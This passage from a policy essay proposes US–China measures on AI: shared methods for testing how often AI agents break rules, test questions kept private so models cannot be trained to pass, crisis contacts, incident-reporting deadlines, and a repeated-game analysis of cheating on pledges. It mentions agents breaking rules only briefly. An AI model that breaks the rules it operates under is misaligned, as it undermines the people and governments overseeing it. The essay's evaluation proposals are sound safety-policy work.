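Agreed tests would provide better evidence. The two governments could agree on a method for measuring how often agents break rules, and each could apply it to the other's released models. Daniel Castro argues in ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) that the two countries could cooperate on such testing without having the same laws. If they shared the test questions, however, developers could train their models to pass. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason. Each government could do the same and share only the method and the results.

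The tests would not cover secret military systems or models still in training, which may be the most dangerous. But sharing tests that measure misbehaviour, without methods for fixing it, is less likely than sharing safety technology to make a rival's agents more useful to its army.

Regular meetings would require few resources and could make the other remedies work better. RAND found that a lack of earlier contact had made it harder for the United States to share nuclear safety technology with China and Pakistan, even when circumstances favoured sharing. But the right people have to attend. At the Geneva talks of May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation turned to politics and trade. Thorbecke also suggests direct exchanges between companies and researchers, who often understand the technology better than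 regulators do.

Meetings alone do not ensure that anyone answers in an emergency. When a Chinese balloon flew over the United States in 2023, the Pentagon tried to reach the Chinese military on a crisis line, and Beijing declined the call. A fixed deadline for acknowledging a message would at least make such a refusal a clear breach. Deadlines for reporting incidents would also help, because a limit of 72 hours leaves less room for dispute than the word "promptly". A government that hid an incident completely could still miss the deadline without being caught, unless the facts came out later.

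Of these remedies, agreed tests would most help governments that mainly fear falling behind, because each needs evidence that the other is making an effort. Deadlines would most strengthen the duty to report incidents. None of these remedies removes the temptation to cheat under strong competition, where breaking the pledge is worth 5 and keeping it is worth 3.

Tests that expose cheating might still help, because the two governments will deal with each other more than once. Suppose that they face the same choice every year and that each permanently stops cooperating once it catches the other cheating. A cheater then gets 5 in the first year and nothing afterwards, while a government that keeps the pledge gets 3 every year. Keeping the pledge is the better choice as long as a government values each year at more than 40 per cent of the year before. If cheating stays hidden for an extra year,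 the threshold rises to about 63 per cent. Tests that expose cheating quickly could therefore make a pledge hold. The withdrawals of 1991–92 were unverified, so they provide no evidence of whether this works. It also requires that the cheated side can still respond the next year. If either government expects a one-year lead in AI to become permanent, the threat to stop cooperating later will not deter it.
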